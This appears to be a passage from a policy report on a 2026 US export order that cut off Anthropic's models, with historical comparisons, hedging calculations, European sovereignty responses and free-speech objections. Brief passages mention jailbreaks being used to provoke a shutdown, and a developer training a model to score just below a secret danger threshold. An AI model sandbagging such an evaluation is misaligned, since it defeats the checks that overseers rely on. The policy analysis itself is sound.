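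Morgan and Kobayashi found no support for this prediction or for several others from the same model. Senders and targets seemed to pay very little attention to each other, at least in the ways the theory requires. Morgan and Kobayashi suggest that researchers instead study how officials enforce laws and how businesses adjust. The compliance inequality rests on a similar view of governments, so it is more useful for working out when a threat would be worth obeying than for predicting who will obey.

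### Intelligence for Ukraine

The closest precedent for withdrawing an AI model from an ally is the American pause in intelligence sharing with Ukraine in March 2025. Like access to a model, intelligence is a service that its supplier can stop within hours. On 28 February, President Trump and the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, argued in front of cameras at the White House. Trump suspended military aid on 3 March, and two days later the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, confirmed that the United States had also paused intelligence sharing, which Ukraine used to find targets and get warning of Russian attacks. On 11 March, at talks in Saudi Arabia, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States agreed to resume military aid and intelligence sharing immediately.

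This looks like successful compellence, and the quick resumption gave Ukraine the assurance that Schelling's argument requires. But weapons deliveries stopped along with intelligence sharing, so it is impossible to tell how much the loss of intelligence mattered. Ukraine also gave up little, because the ceasefire it accepted would begin only if Russia agreed.

In November 2025 Reuters reported that American officials had threatened to cut intelligence and weapons again to press Ukraine to accept a 28-point peace plan that would have required it to give up territory. Ukraine negotiated changes instead of accepting the plan as written. It still depended heavily on American intelligence, but *C* was now far higher.

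### China's rare-earth controls

In 2025 China also cut supplies to a much stronger opponent, the United States. Rare earths are a group of metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and electronics, and China refines about 90 per cent of the world's supply. On 4 April, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets made with them. Shipments slowed, and in May Ford closed a car factory in Chicago for a week because it was short of magnets.

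The United States responded with withdrawals of its own. In late May the Commerce Department sent letters to makers of chip-design software restricting their sales to China. It lifted the restrictions in early July, after the two governments reached a deal that included rare earths. Unlike the June 2026 order, these letters targeted a rival whose companies used the product, and American negotiators could offer to lift the restrictions in exchange for concessions.

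The pattern repeated in the autumn. On 9 October China announced wider controls that would have covered some foreign-made goods containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff. After he met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, on 30 October, China suspended the new controls for a year. The United States suspended a recent rule extending its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist.

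China gained something here because the Americans could not replace its refineries quickly and gave up little by suspending a month-old rule. China also made concessions, since each side depended on the other. The licences delayed magnet shipments to carmakers in Europe, India and Japan that had no part in the dispute, so those carmakers had little reason to think that good behaviour would keep their supplies safe.

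According to Drezner, China had weakened its own power this way before, when it withheld rare earths from Japan during a 2010 dispute. But the long-term damage was limited, since China could still stop an American car factory fifteen years later.

### A court's email and a bank's dollars

The United States has also used its control over services against individual organisations. In February 2025 it sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, over the court's arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) describes how Khan reportedly lost access to his email, which Microsoft hosted. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him. It later corrected this testimony, after reports that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose the service entirely.

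The sanction affected the supplier, and through it the court's email, but did not change the court's decision. In July 2025 the court's judges rejected an Israeli request to withdraw the warrant. If the court had given way, it would have lost its claim to independence, which it values more than an email service.

The Swiss bank MBaer gave up much faster. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed to bar American banks from holding accounts for it, which would have cut off its access to dollars. The next day, Chavez reports, MBaer dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation. The Treasury never finalised the measure. The case fits Drezner's argument that threats succeed before anyone carries them out, but it is a poor example of persuasion because the Swiss authorities had already moved to close the bank and the American proposal made its position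 hopeless.

### Rivals who do not depend on the model

American officials defended the June order partly as protection against countries such as China and Russia. It would have been almost worthless as a threat to China. Anthropic already kept its products out of the country, so *v* was close to zero for anyone who obeyed the company's terms. Some Chinese groups reach American models through false accounts, but developers ban those accounts whenever they find them, regardless of what the Chinese government does, so *p* and *q* are about equal and the threat is again worth almost nothing. Open-weight models also keep *T* short.

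Miller found much the same with nuclear weapons. After the late 1970s, only governments with few ties to the United States kept trying to build the bomb, and those governments had the least to fear from US sanctions. Drezner describes a related paradox in which states are most eager to sanction the targets least likely to give in.

Washington could gain leverage over a rival by giving it access to a technology and then threatening to withdraw that access. This may be reasonable for an ordinary product, such as chip-design software, but it defeats the purpose of restricting a dangerous AI capability. The rival could use the model to find software flaws while it had access, and would keep the results afterwards.

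A promise of access avoids this problem until the supplier has to keep it. In Saunders and colleagues, Coe mirrors Schelling's point about threats with one about rewards, arguing that American offers failed to stop the French and Pakistani nuclear programmes because both countries expected to get the benefits whatever they did. A promise of access to AI models would have the same weakness if the rival expected to have similar models within months anyway.

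### Allies who do depend on it

Allied countries have more to lose. Their companies and public services use American models every day, and few of these countries have a comparable supplier at home. In the model, *v* is high and *T* may be long, so a threat against them could be worth a lot. Drezner adds that a state controlling a hub can coerce allies as easily as adversaries.

The June order wasted much of this potential leverage, because allied users could do nothing to avoid the cut-off or end it. Afterwards, an allied government had reason to raise its estimate of *q*, and may have raised its estimate of *p* too. If both rise by the same amount, the difference between them does not change, and the threat is worth no more than before. The ally also has more reason to hedge, which shortens *T*. Written assurances of supply could lower *q*, if allies believed them.

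The European Union's reaction suggests that such a threat could give some leverage, but probably not enough to change EU law. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* quotes Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, as saying just after the controls ended that the EU hoped to get Mythos through Project Glasswing. In the meantime, he said, it had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. He added that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". The EU wanted the model, but it had a partial substitute, and changing its laws would have been a very large concession to make for access.

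A few days earlier, the EU and several European governments had joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of critical minerals and AI equipment. The timing is weak evidence that the cut-off made them more cooperative, because they had their own reasons for wanting secure supplies, and Axios reports the agreement as a contrast with the restrictions on models, not as a result of them. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere said governments were concluding that they would work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't".

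Companies in allied countries may give way even when their governments do not. After the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, European governments told their companies that they could keep trading there, but many large companies left anyway because they needed the American market. A threat to withdraw AI could work the same way. A European bank might drop a customer that Washington disliked in order to keep its access to a model, even while its government refused to change any laws.

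### The company that supplies it

Only Anthropic had received demands and warnings before the June order. It resisted them, then made concessions once the order was in force.

Sanctions research suggests the opposite, since threats often work and imposed sanctions mostly fail. Fuhrmann explains the exceptions by arguing that imposed measures can succeed when the target underestimated how likely or how damaging they would be, and this may apply here. Nobody had used export controls against a running AI model before, and Anthropic had reason to doubt that the law allowed it. The company may also not have expected an order that covered its own foreign staff and that it could obey only by switching off both models for everyone.

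The measure also worked because the government eventually asked for something Anthropic could do. Talks had stalled while officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no company could honestly promise. Once officials were willing to accept a better filter and closer cooperation, *C* fell to a level Anthropic could easily bear, especially since it already wanted better filters and had its own reasons to work with government testers.

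The Defense Department had put *C* much higher in February, when Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions on military use. The company could also fight the department's penalties in court while selling Claude to everyone else. In June it could not sell its two best models to anyone until the government relented.

The order was a warning to other developers not to bypass the government's review. The prohibited act and the penalty are clear, and the companies would lose a great deal, so this threat meets more of the conditions for deterrence than anything the order implied for foreign governments. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI decided to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which is consistent with deterrence. But OpenAI might have agreed to a direct request from the White House even if Fable 5 had never gone offline.

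The threat is again weakened by *q*, the chance that a company will suffer even if it cooperates. Anthropic says that officials tested Fable 5 and then approved its launch. A developer that believes this has learned that taking part in the review offers limited protection. A developer that instead believes the administration, which says Anthropic refused to fix a dangerous flaw, has more reason to cooperate.

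## Does the power to withdraw create vulnerability?

After the June 2026 order, anyone outside the United States who relied on an American AI model had to consider the possibility of a longer cut-off. These users are vulnerable because their work stops if they lose access. Withdrawal can also hurt the supplying state, because foreign customers may buy elsewhere, allies may trust it less, and allied defenders may lose tools they use to repair software that the state's own citizens run. Attackers may also try to seize the controls that shut off a widely used model, and a single mistaken shutdown would affect users everywhere at once.

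### The value of a fallback

A useful fallback has to be a different model, not the same model bought from a second cloud platform. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that customers of the major platforms all lost Fable 5 at the same time in June, because the order bound Anthropic rather than the platforms.

Suppose, as before, that a country gets *v* = $10 million of value a month from a foreign model and would need 12 months to replace it. If the chance of a cut-off is 10 per cent, its expected loss is 0.1 × 10 × 12 = $12 million. Now suppose it prepares a substitute in advance, so that replacement takes only three months. The expected loss falls to 0.1 × 10 × 3 = $3 million, which makes the preparation worth up to $9 million. In general:

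value of a hedge = *p* × *v* × (*T* before − *T* after)

The same preparation cuts the supplier's leverage to a quarter, because the most the supplier can extract by threatening a cutoff is proportional to the replacement time. This leverage stays reduced even if the supplier never cuts anyone off again, and a later promise of good behaviour does not restore the old dependence.

A short cut-off like the one in June justifies only a cheap hedge. Fable 5 was offline for about 0.6 of a month, so a substitute that took three months to start would have been useless, and one that started instantly would have been worth at most 0.1 × 10 × 0.6 = $0.6 million. Giving up the foreign model entirely can also cost more than keeping a substitute in reserve. If the replacement is 5 per cent less useful, the country loses $0.5 million a month, which adds up to the full $9 million after 18 months.

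A second supplier helps most if the two are unlikely to fail together. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being cut off, the chance of losing both is 1 per cent. If a single government order would remove both, the chance of losing both is still 10 per cent. In June a second American supplier was enough, because the order covered only Anthropic's models. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, by RAND Europe analyst Shamir (2026), expected little short-term harm for this reason. It added that European public services and critical infrastructure did not yet depend heavily on American models. Their dependence could grow quickly.

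Hedging need not mean isolation. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, model a government that weighs the benefits of international openness against the risks of exposure. Each extra step towards openness brings a smaller benefit, while the risk grows steadily. In simplified notation, the best degree of openness, from 0 for isolation to 1 for full openness, is:

openness = *b* / *r* − 1 / *k*

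Here *b* is the weight the government gives to the benefits, *r* is the harm from exposure, and *k* measures how quickly the benefits build up. With invented values of *b* = 0.5, *r* = 0.625 and *k* = 10, the best openness is 0.7. If a cut-off persuades the government that exposure is twice as harmful as it had assumed, the best openness drops to 0.3, so a scare can justify reducing dependence sharply without ending it.

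### Britain's bomb and the McMahon Act

Britain lost access to a far more important American technology, the atomic bomb, in 1946. Britain had started the world's first project to design an atomic bomb in 1941, and it merged its work with the American effort under the Quebec Agreement of 1943. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill signed a note promising full collaboration after the war. Both documents were secret, and after Roosevelt's death American officials could not find their copy of the note.

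Congress therefore knew of neither promise when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, often called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. The Act banned sharing atomic weapons information with any foreign country, including Britain. McMahon later told Churchill that Congress would not have passed such a law if it had seen the Quebec Agreement.

On 8 January 1947 a small group of British ministers under Clement Attlee decided to build an atomic bomb independently. The government did not announce the decision to Parliament until May 1948. By the time Churchill returned to office in 1951, Attlee's government had spent nearly £100 million on the project without telling Parliament the sum. Britain tested its first bomb off Australia on 3 October 1952.

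The McMahon Act was only part of the reason Britain built its own bomb. Attlee's ministers had approved a reactor to make plutonium in December 1945, more than seven months before the Act became law. They also feared that the United States would withdraw from European affairs and that Britain would cease to be a great power. Britain would probably have wanted its own bomb even with full American help. Losing that help strengthened the case for building one. It also made the work slower and more expensive, because British scientists had to rediscover things their American colleagues already knew.

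Britain's independence later helped it regain access. It first successfully tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1957, and in July 1958 it signed an agreement with the United States to share nuclear weapons information again. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had also made the American government keener to cooperate. But Britain did not stay fully independent. Its production had been slow, with only 14 atomic bombs in stock in 1956, so the Royal Air Force carried American bombs for some years. Britain later bought American missiles for its submarines.

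### French computers and the Plan Calcul

In the mid-1960s the United States refused export licences for powerful computers that France's atomic energy commission wanted from IBM and Control Data, because it did not want to help France build a hydrogen bomb. Control Data's 6600, released in 1964, was the fastest computer in the world. France had never had the machines, so the United States was denying access rather than withdrawing it, but the refusal still made the French government worry about depending on American suppliers.

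In July 1966, President Charles de Gaulle approved the Plan Calcul, a programme to create a national computer industry. Its two main causes were the refused licences and General Electric's 1964 purchase of a majority stake in Machines Bull, the leading French computer maker. The purchase probably did more to shape the plan, which concentrated on ordinary commercial computers rather than a rival to the 6600.

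The state merged French firms into a new company, Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII), and supported it with subsidies and public orders. One of CII's first large computers was an American design that it sold under licence. After ten years of support, CII was still not a strong competitor to IBM. In 1976 it merged with Honeywell-Bull, which left the American company Honeywell with nearly half of the combined firm. The plan had more lasting results in research. It created the institute now called Inria, where Louis Pouzin's team built Cyclades, an experimental network whose design influenced the internet.

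The refusal also failed to stop France from developing a hydrogen bomb, which it tested in August 1968. The refusal may have delayed the test, but it also gave American computer companies a subsidised, though weak, competitor.

### Satellite navigation

The US Air Force built the Global Positioning System (GPS) for military use and let civilians receive a less accurate signal. It also added errors to that signal on purpose, a practice called Selective Availability, so a civilian receiver could be wrong by up to about 100 metres. President Clinton ended the practice in May 2000, and typical errors shrank to between 10 and 20 metres. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS to a particular region in a crisis.

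Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the mere possibility of being denied GPS drove Europe to build Galileo, China to build BeiDou and Russia to revive its Soviet-era system, GLONASS. They put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars. The timing of Galileo partly supports their argument. European governments approved its development in 2002, two years after the GPS signal had improved, so better accuracy did not remove their wish for their own system. In December 2001 the French president, Jacques Chirac, had warned that without Galileo Europe would become a vassal of the United States. The same month, the US deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to European defence ministers to object to the project.

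But European governments also wanted contracts for their space companies, a share of the market for receivers, and a system under civilian control. The planned partnership with private investors collapsed in 2007, and the EU took over the cost. That September, the United States announced that its next generation of GPS satellites would not be able to add the deliberate errors. EU governments agreed to fund Galileo anyway two months later. Galileo began offering services in December 2016 and had cost roughly €10 billion by 2020.

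China had stronger military reasons to build its own satellite navigation system, because it was very unlikely to let its missiles depend indefinitely on an opponent's satellites. It approved BeiDou in 1994 and completed worldwide coverage in 2020. Press reports put the cost at about $10 billion. Retired Chinese officers have said that missiles went astray near Taiwan in 1996 because the United States interfered with GPS. No independent evidence confirms this, and the programme had already begun, so the incident can at most have sped it up.

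The duplication did have some benefits. Modern phones combine several systems to find a position faster. When Galileo's signals failed for about a week in July 2019, most users didn't notice because their receivers fell back on GPS.

### Reactions before and after June 2026

These national programmes took between six and 26 years to reach an outcome, whether a first bomb, a working satellite system or the failure of a computer company. By December 2026, the AI controls had been over for less than six months, and the reaction consisted mostly of statements and plans. Several of the more substantial measures had begun before the order.

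| Response | Kind | Begun | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls by European politicians for independent AI | Statements | June, after the order | No binding effect |
| EU technology sovereignty package | Proposed laws and an investment target | 3 June, before the order | Its cloud and AI law is still a proposal |
| French AI and Digital Council's note | Advice | June, after the order | No binding effect |
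| Britain's Sovereign AI Unit | £500 million of public money | 2025 | Investing in British firms since April 2026 |
| British open-weight model | Research project | Before the order | Release due in late 2026 |
| Large European companies combining several models | Business practice | Before the order | Spreading, partly to save money |

*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that those who control such infrastructure can unplug it. The British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. But Shamir quotes his Finnish colleague Aura Salla as saying that Europe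 was "better off without these models" because their safeguards were too weak.

The EU's main legal response is the Cloud and AI Development Act. The European Commission proposed it nine days before the order, so the order cannot have caused it. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) traces the idea to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. The European Parliament's official summary, *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), lists faster permits for data centres, support for European cloud and AI suppliers, and common rules for public purchasing. The aim is to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years.

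The purchasing rules address cut-offs most directly. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* describes four levels of assurance, meant to stop any supplier from switching off sensitive public services. Suppliers at the fourth and strictest level must keep sensitive data inside the EU, be free of foreign control, and have effective control over critical software, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* reports that the Commission could recognise suppliers from approved foreign countries for the third level. National governments would decide which level each of their public services needs.

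Private hospitals, banks and power companies would not have to follow these rules. Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission publishes proposal for act to reduce reliance on foreign cloud* (2026) notes that companies in these critical sectors could choose to apply similar criteria, and that the Commission might later require some of them to assess and reduce their risks. The proposal also encourages public bodies to use several suppliers. This is closer to the hedge in the calculation above than a ban on American services would be.

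The Act may change less than its name suggests. Nolan reports that only about 10 per cent of cloud contracts would carry a strong sovereignty requirement, leaving the rest open to all suppliers. The wider package aims for €422 billion of investment over a decade, but the Commission had not confirmed where the money would come from when it presented the package. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble". *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion and Warso, 2026) concludes that the proposal is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build up European alternatives, partly because it treats dependence on foreign suppliers as an information security problem.

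Members of the European Parliament were still working on the law in November. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that they wanted it to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help European companies grow. Many foreign suppliers consider it discriminatory. The German Marshall Fund expects that, even if the law passes, many of its provisions will take effect only after President Trump has left office.

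The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), a direct response to the order, calls for European preference in public purchasing, more demand from large European companies, and a share of public computing power for frontier research. It also warns that running an American model in a French data centre might help France negotiate but would not prevent a cut-off. The warning is correct for a service like Fable 5, because the American developer has to obey its government wherever the computers are. The council also saw a chance to recruit foreign staff affected by the restrictions at American companies.

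Britain has spent more than most European countries, though mainly under earlier plans. Woodward and Rogoyski count £2 billion to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030 and a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, which includes a £750 million supercomputer. A group of British companies is training the planned open-weight model on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol that uses about 5 megawatts of power. A single cluster for training a frontier model uses 25 to 35 times as much. The British model could keep basic services running during a cut-off, but it is unlikely to match Fable 5.

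### Chinese open models as a fallback

An organisation that wants a capable model outside Washington's control can download a Chinese one. If it stores the weights and has computers to run them, neither the American nor the Chinese government can easily take the model away. Res Publica's *Fable Follies Sharpen Europe's Sovereignty Conundrum* notes that Chinese models account for a large and growing share of traffic through routing services, which send each request to a suitable model. The article also reports that Siemens, Renault and Orange spoke at a Paris conference in June about combining American, Chinese and European models.

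The June order probably explains little of that growth. Companies had already adopted routing to save money, and Shamir observes that many users prefer Chinese models because they are cheaper. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley showed in 2024 that routing could cut the cost of answering general questions by more than 85 per cent with a 5 per cent loss of performance. A company that already routes its requests this way can add a fallback at almost no extra cost, though it still has to test how its systems behave when the model changes.

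Chinese models bring other risks. Res Publica doubts that Europeans would accept them for sensitive work, and Beijing could stop its companies from publishing future models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, 179 founders and companies wrote to the US administration in July to defend open models, in response to reports that the United States might restrict access to Chinese ones. The largest models also need expensive hardware. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run Kimi K3, so a hospital that downloaded the weights would still need suitable hardware to use the model.

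### What the supplying state can lose

The Trump administration had been promoting exports of American AI when it issued the order. Under a programme Trump created in July 2025, companies were to sell allies complete packages of chips, software and models, with government support. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told Axios that the sudden withdrawal showed the programme's strategy was "no longer relevant" to decision-makers. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* also cites people in the technology industry who expected foreign customers to hesitate before committing to American systems. The White House said it was balancing innovation with national security.

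Cameron Kerry saw a similar loss of trust as acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance. President Obama assured Americans that one of the programmes did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. Kerry (2026) recalls in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* that foreign customers began looking for alternatives and that distrust continued even after the government changed its rules. The EU's highest court has since struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States.

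Yet most European customers stayed with American technology companies through thirteen years of distrust, which produced new laws, court cases and data centres on European soil. According to EU figures that Nolan cites, the Union depends on non-EU countries for 70 per cent of its cloud computing and more than 80 per cent of its technology overall. Kerry's comparison is therefore better evidence of political damage than of lost sales. The warnings after June were predictions, and there is not yet good public evidence of how many customers left.

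Cutting off allied defenders can also hurt the United States, though less visibly. When a foreign member of Project Glasswing finds a flaw in widely used software, the repair protects Americans too. If the United States withdraws that member's access, American users may wait longer for a patch.

The supplying state can also lose skilled workers. The June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, whom Shamir considers crucial to developing its models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford University's finding that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had already fallen by 89 per cent since 2017. An export order that may stop foreign engineers from doing their jobs gives them another reason to work elsewhere.

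### The off switch as a target

Anthropic carried out the June order by switching off the models through the controls it normally uses to run its service. Any provider needs such controls, for example to stop a faulty model, and a hostile state could try to seize them.

Other industries have faced this problem. In 2010 the security researchers Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria warned that electricity companies were installing millions of smart meters with a remote off switch, meant mainly for disconnecting customers who did not pay. An attacker who took control of the system could cut off power to a whole country's homes. In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers entered the management network of Viasat's KA-SAT satellite service and sent commands that disabled tens of thousands of modems across Europe. The attack, which Western governments blamed on Russia, cut off remote monitoring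 of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany.

An attacker who wanted to take an AI model away from defenders might not need to break into its provider. In June, a report of one jailbreak was enough to cause a shutdown, so an attacker could look for a jailbreak and make sure the authorities heard about it. There is no sign that Amazon meant its warning that way, but officials who act faster on such reports have less time to check whether someone is manipulating them.

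An attacker could also forge a withdrawal order. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customer data to hackers who posed as police officers making urgent requests. Forging an order to withdraw a famous model would be harder, because the company would call the government department to check. The danger would grow if a government demanded a permanent electronic switch that could withdraw the model without the company's help.

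A single point of failure can also do harm without an attacker. In a July 2026 joint statement, which Woodward and Rogoyski discuss, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and that outsiders cannot inspect these models. Their argument is sound, although several of these companies profit when people use open models. If most hospitals in a region used one model to check their software, a bad update, a bankruptcy or a mistaken order would affect them all on the same day.

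### Concentration and the wish for access

Most countries cannot respond to a cut-off by building their own frontier model. The United States hosts about 74 per cent of the world's large clusters of AI processors and Europe just under 5 per cent, according to Res Publica. The fifty top-ranked foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on, all come from the United States or China, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A cluster of 100,000 processors costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and the cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

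The hedging formula shows how much a country would have to depend on foreign models to justify different levels of spending. With the same 10 per cent chance of a cut-off and the same nine months saved, a $5 billion cluster would pay for itself as a hedge only if foreign models were worth about $5.6 billion a month to the country. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that computers for running open-weight or licensed models in essential services would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. At $100 million, the required value falls to about $111 million a month. That is realistic for a large economy but probably not for a small one, which would do better to share the cost with its neighbours.

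Many national programmes also replace one form of dependence on the United States with another. Kerry counts some 46 governments funding about 135 AI sovereignty projects. About 70 per cent of the projects in a CNAS index involve a foreign partner, usually an American one. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly committed about $148 billion to AI since early 2024, but it buys American chips and has accepted limits on its cooperation with China. Such a country gains computing power but is still exposed to Washington's decisions.

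Strict independence can make a country less secure. Res Publica points out that the EU's most sensitive services, which would face the strictest rules on foreign suppliers, might have to use European models that are worse at finding software flaws. This would protect those services from an American cut-off but make them easier to hack.

Allied governments have therefore sought access as well as alternatives. The EU waited about two months for Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring and still wanted access after the June order. Shamir argues that Europe should both develop its own AI and seek partnerships with American companies, because doing only one leaves it exposed.

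Shamir proposes making American developers depend on Europe in return. These developers are short of computing power, and Anthropic agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent a rival's data centres. If Europe hosted many of the computers they need, a cut-off would also hurt them, and they would have a reason to lobby against it. But Europe would first have to build the data centres, and its companies pay roughly twice as much for electricity as their American competitors.

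## What are the main objections to restricted access as state power?

A country with a good substitute loses little when Washington withdraws an American AI model, but whether Washington should have that power is a separate question. Some critics fear that officials will use the power to make developers dependent on them, reward their friends, or restrict speech. Others worry about the people who lose access, what the state does with the capabilities it keeps, and how rivals will react. Another group thinks controls on access are far too weak.

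### Arbitrary decisions and favouritism

Officials who apply secret criteria can favour companies they like without outsiders noticing. Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, raised this concern in August 2026 in its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026). It asked federal agencies for the unpublished framework for reviewing new models, the names of the companies taking part, and the legal authority the government was relying on. It cited a Wall Street Journal report that President Trump takes a close personal interest in how much companies donate to his political causes. Protect Democracy has no evidence that a donation changed a decision about a model, but it argues that the public cannot rule this out while the criteria and the participants are secret.

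Anthropic had more specific grounds for suspicion, because it was already in court with the Pentagon when the Commerce Department cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, found it suspicious that the government discovered a threat in the new model just after failing to punish the company by other means. The day after the order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic.

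The best evidence against favouritism is that the White House also held back GPT-5.6, although its developer, OpenAI, had a deal with the Pentagon. But OpenAI only had to delay a launch, while Anthropic lost two models that customers were already using. Some secrecy about the test is also reasonable, since a developer that knew exactly what it was could train its model to score just below the threshold.

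Retaliation is therefore possible but unproven. The charge of arbitrariness is stronger because it does not depend on anyone's motives. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight. It objects that officials acted on a single jailbreak report, after the launch and without an agreed threshold, so outsiders could not tell a safety measure from a punishment. Anthropic warned that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases. Officials could publish who decides and how much danger is too much while keeping the test questions secret.

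### The price of trusted status

Companies may also give up some independence to stay on good terms with the government. RUSI argues that early access arrangements can protect a developer from competitors and help it win public contracts. Without a common standard, each developer negotiates alone, and one that the Pentagon has just labelled a supply-chain risk is in a poor position to refuse a "voluntary" request. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a national security directive of 5 June told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. A developer that wants federal customers therefore has a financial reason to drop such limits.

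Restricted access can also disadvantage competitors of the approved users. Security firms in Project Glasswing, such as CrowdStrike, could check their own code with Claude Mythos Preview, but a start-up selling similar products could not unless Anthropic admitted it.

If a model is too dangerous to release to everyone, however, some users have to get access before others. RUSI accepts that there are good reasons for graded access, including vetting experts and controlling where they use the model. Starting with large suppliers also makes sense, because a repair to widely used software protects millions of people who never use the model. Companies drew up the first access lists themselves, so removing the government would not remove the advantage of being on one.

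Those repairs seem to justify a head start of a few months, but a permanent list with no published way to join is harder to justify. The evidence that developers have lost their independence is mixed. Anthropic kept fighting the Pentagon in court while other agencies used its models, and OpenAI complained openly about the limited launch of GPT-5.6. But OpenAI complied, and Anthropic accepted continuing obligations to get its models back.

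### Are a model's answers speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means blocking publication instead of punishing it afterwards. If a model's answers are speech, requiring a company to get a licence before sending them looks like prior restraint.

In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026), a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, gives two reasons for treating a chatbot's answers as speech. The first is the right to receive information. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a legal requirement that an American return a card confirming he wanted his copy of the *Peking Review*, a Chinese magazine, before the post office would deliver it. Barthold argues that if Americans have a right to read foreign propaganda, they also have a right to read what a chatbot writes. The second reason is that developers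 make editorial choices when they select training data and decide what a model should refuse to do.

Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, reply that a model does not intend to communicate anything, so its outputs are not speech and users cannot claim a right to receive them as speech. Barthold thinks the effect on the reader matters more than where the text came from. Salib (2024), a law professor, takes a position in between, arguing that no protected speaker communicates through the outputs but that the First Amendment still gives some protection to tools that help people speak, such as loudspeakers.

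Courts have not resolved whether AI output is protected speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies over her teenage son's suicide proceed. The judge was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, and the parties later settled. Lyons (2026) argues in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that many outputs are protected speech.

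The right to receive information would help only some of the people the June order affected. A French student in Boston could invoke it, but the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreigners outside US territory have no First Amendment rights. A company in Paris would therefore have to rely on Anthropic's right to speak to it, and that right depends on Barthold's argument about editorial choices.

Even if a model's answers are speech, the government could probably restrict some dangerous ones. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) cites a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping designated terrorist groups, even by teaching them to resolve conflicts peacefully. The government did not have to prove that the groups were about to attack the United States. By that reasoning, the government has a good case for stopping a model from teaching someone to make a biological weapon.

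But Mark and Scher also explain that a licensing system for speech normally needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and that the government must justify a refusal. The June letter set no criteria for a licence and no end date. Justice Department lawyers identified a similar problem in 1981, when Commerce proposed licensing exports of technical data. Their opinion, *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations*, available from the Knight First Amendment Institute, warned that courts might well strike down such broad rules. If Fable 5's answers are speech, a ban on all of them, including recipes, would be even harder to defend.

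### Bernstein v. United States

Many people in the technology industry believe that a court settled this in the 1990s by ruling that code is speech. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed an export licence to publish the source code, his academic paper about it, and instructions in English. After he sued in 1995, the department stopped requiring a licence for the paper.

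In Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as economists use graphs. The government replied that source code also makes computers do things, but the majority held that this did not cancel its protection. They also objected to how the licensing system worked:

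- officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy;
- there was no time limit once an application reached the president;
- a disappointed applicant could not go to court.

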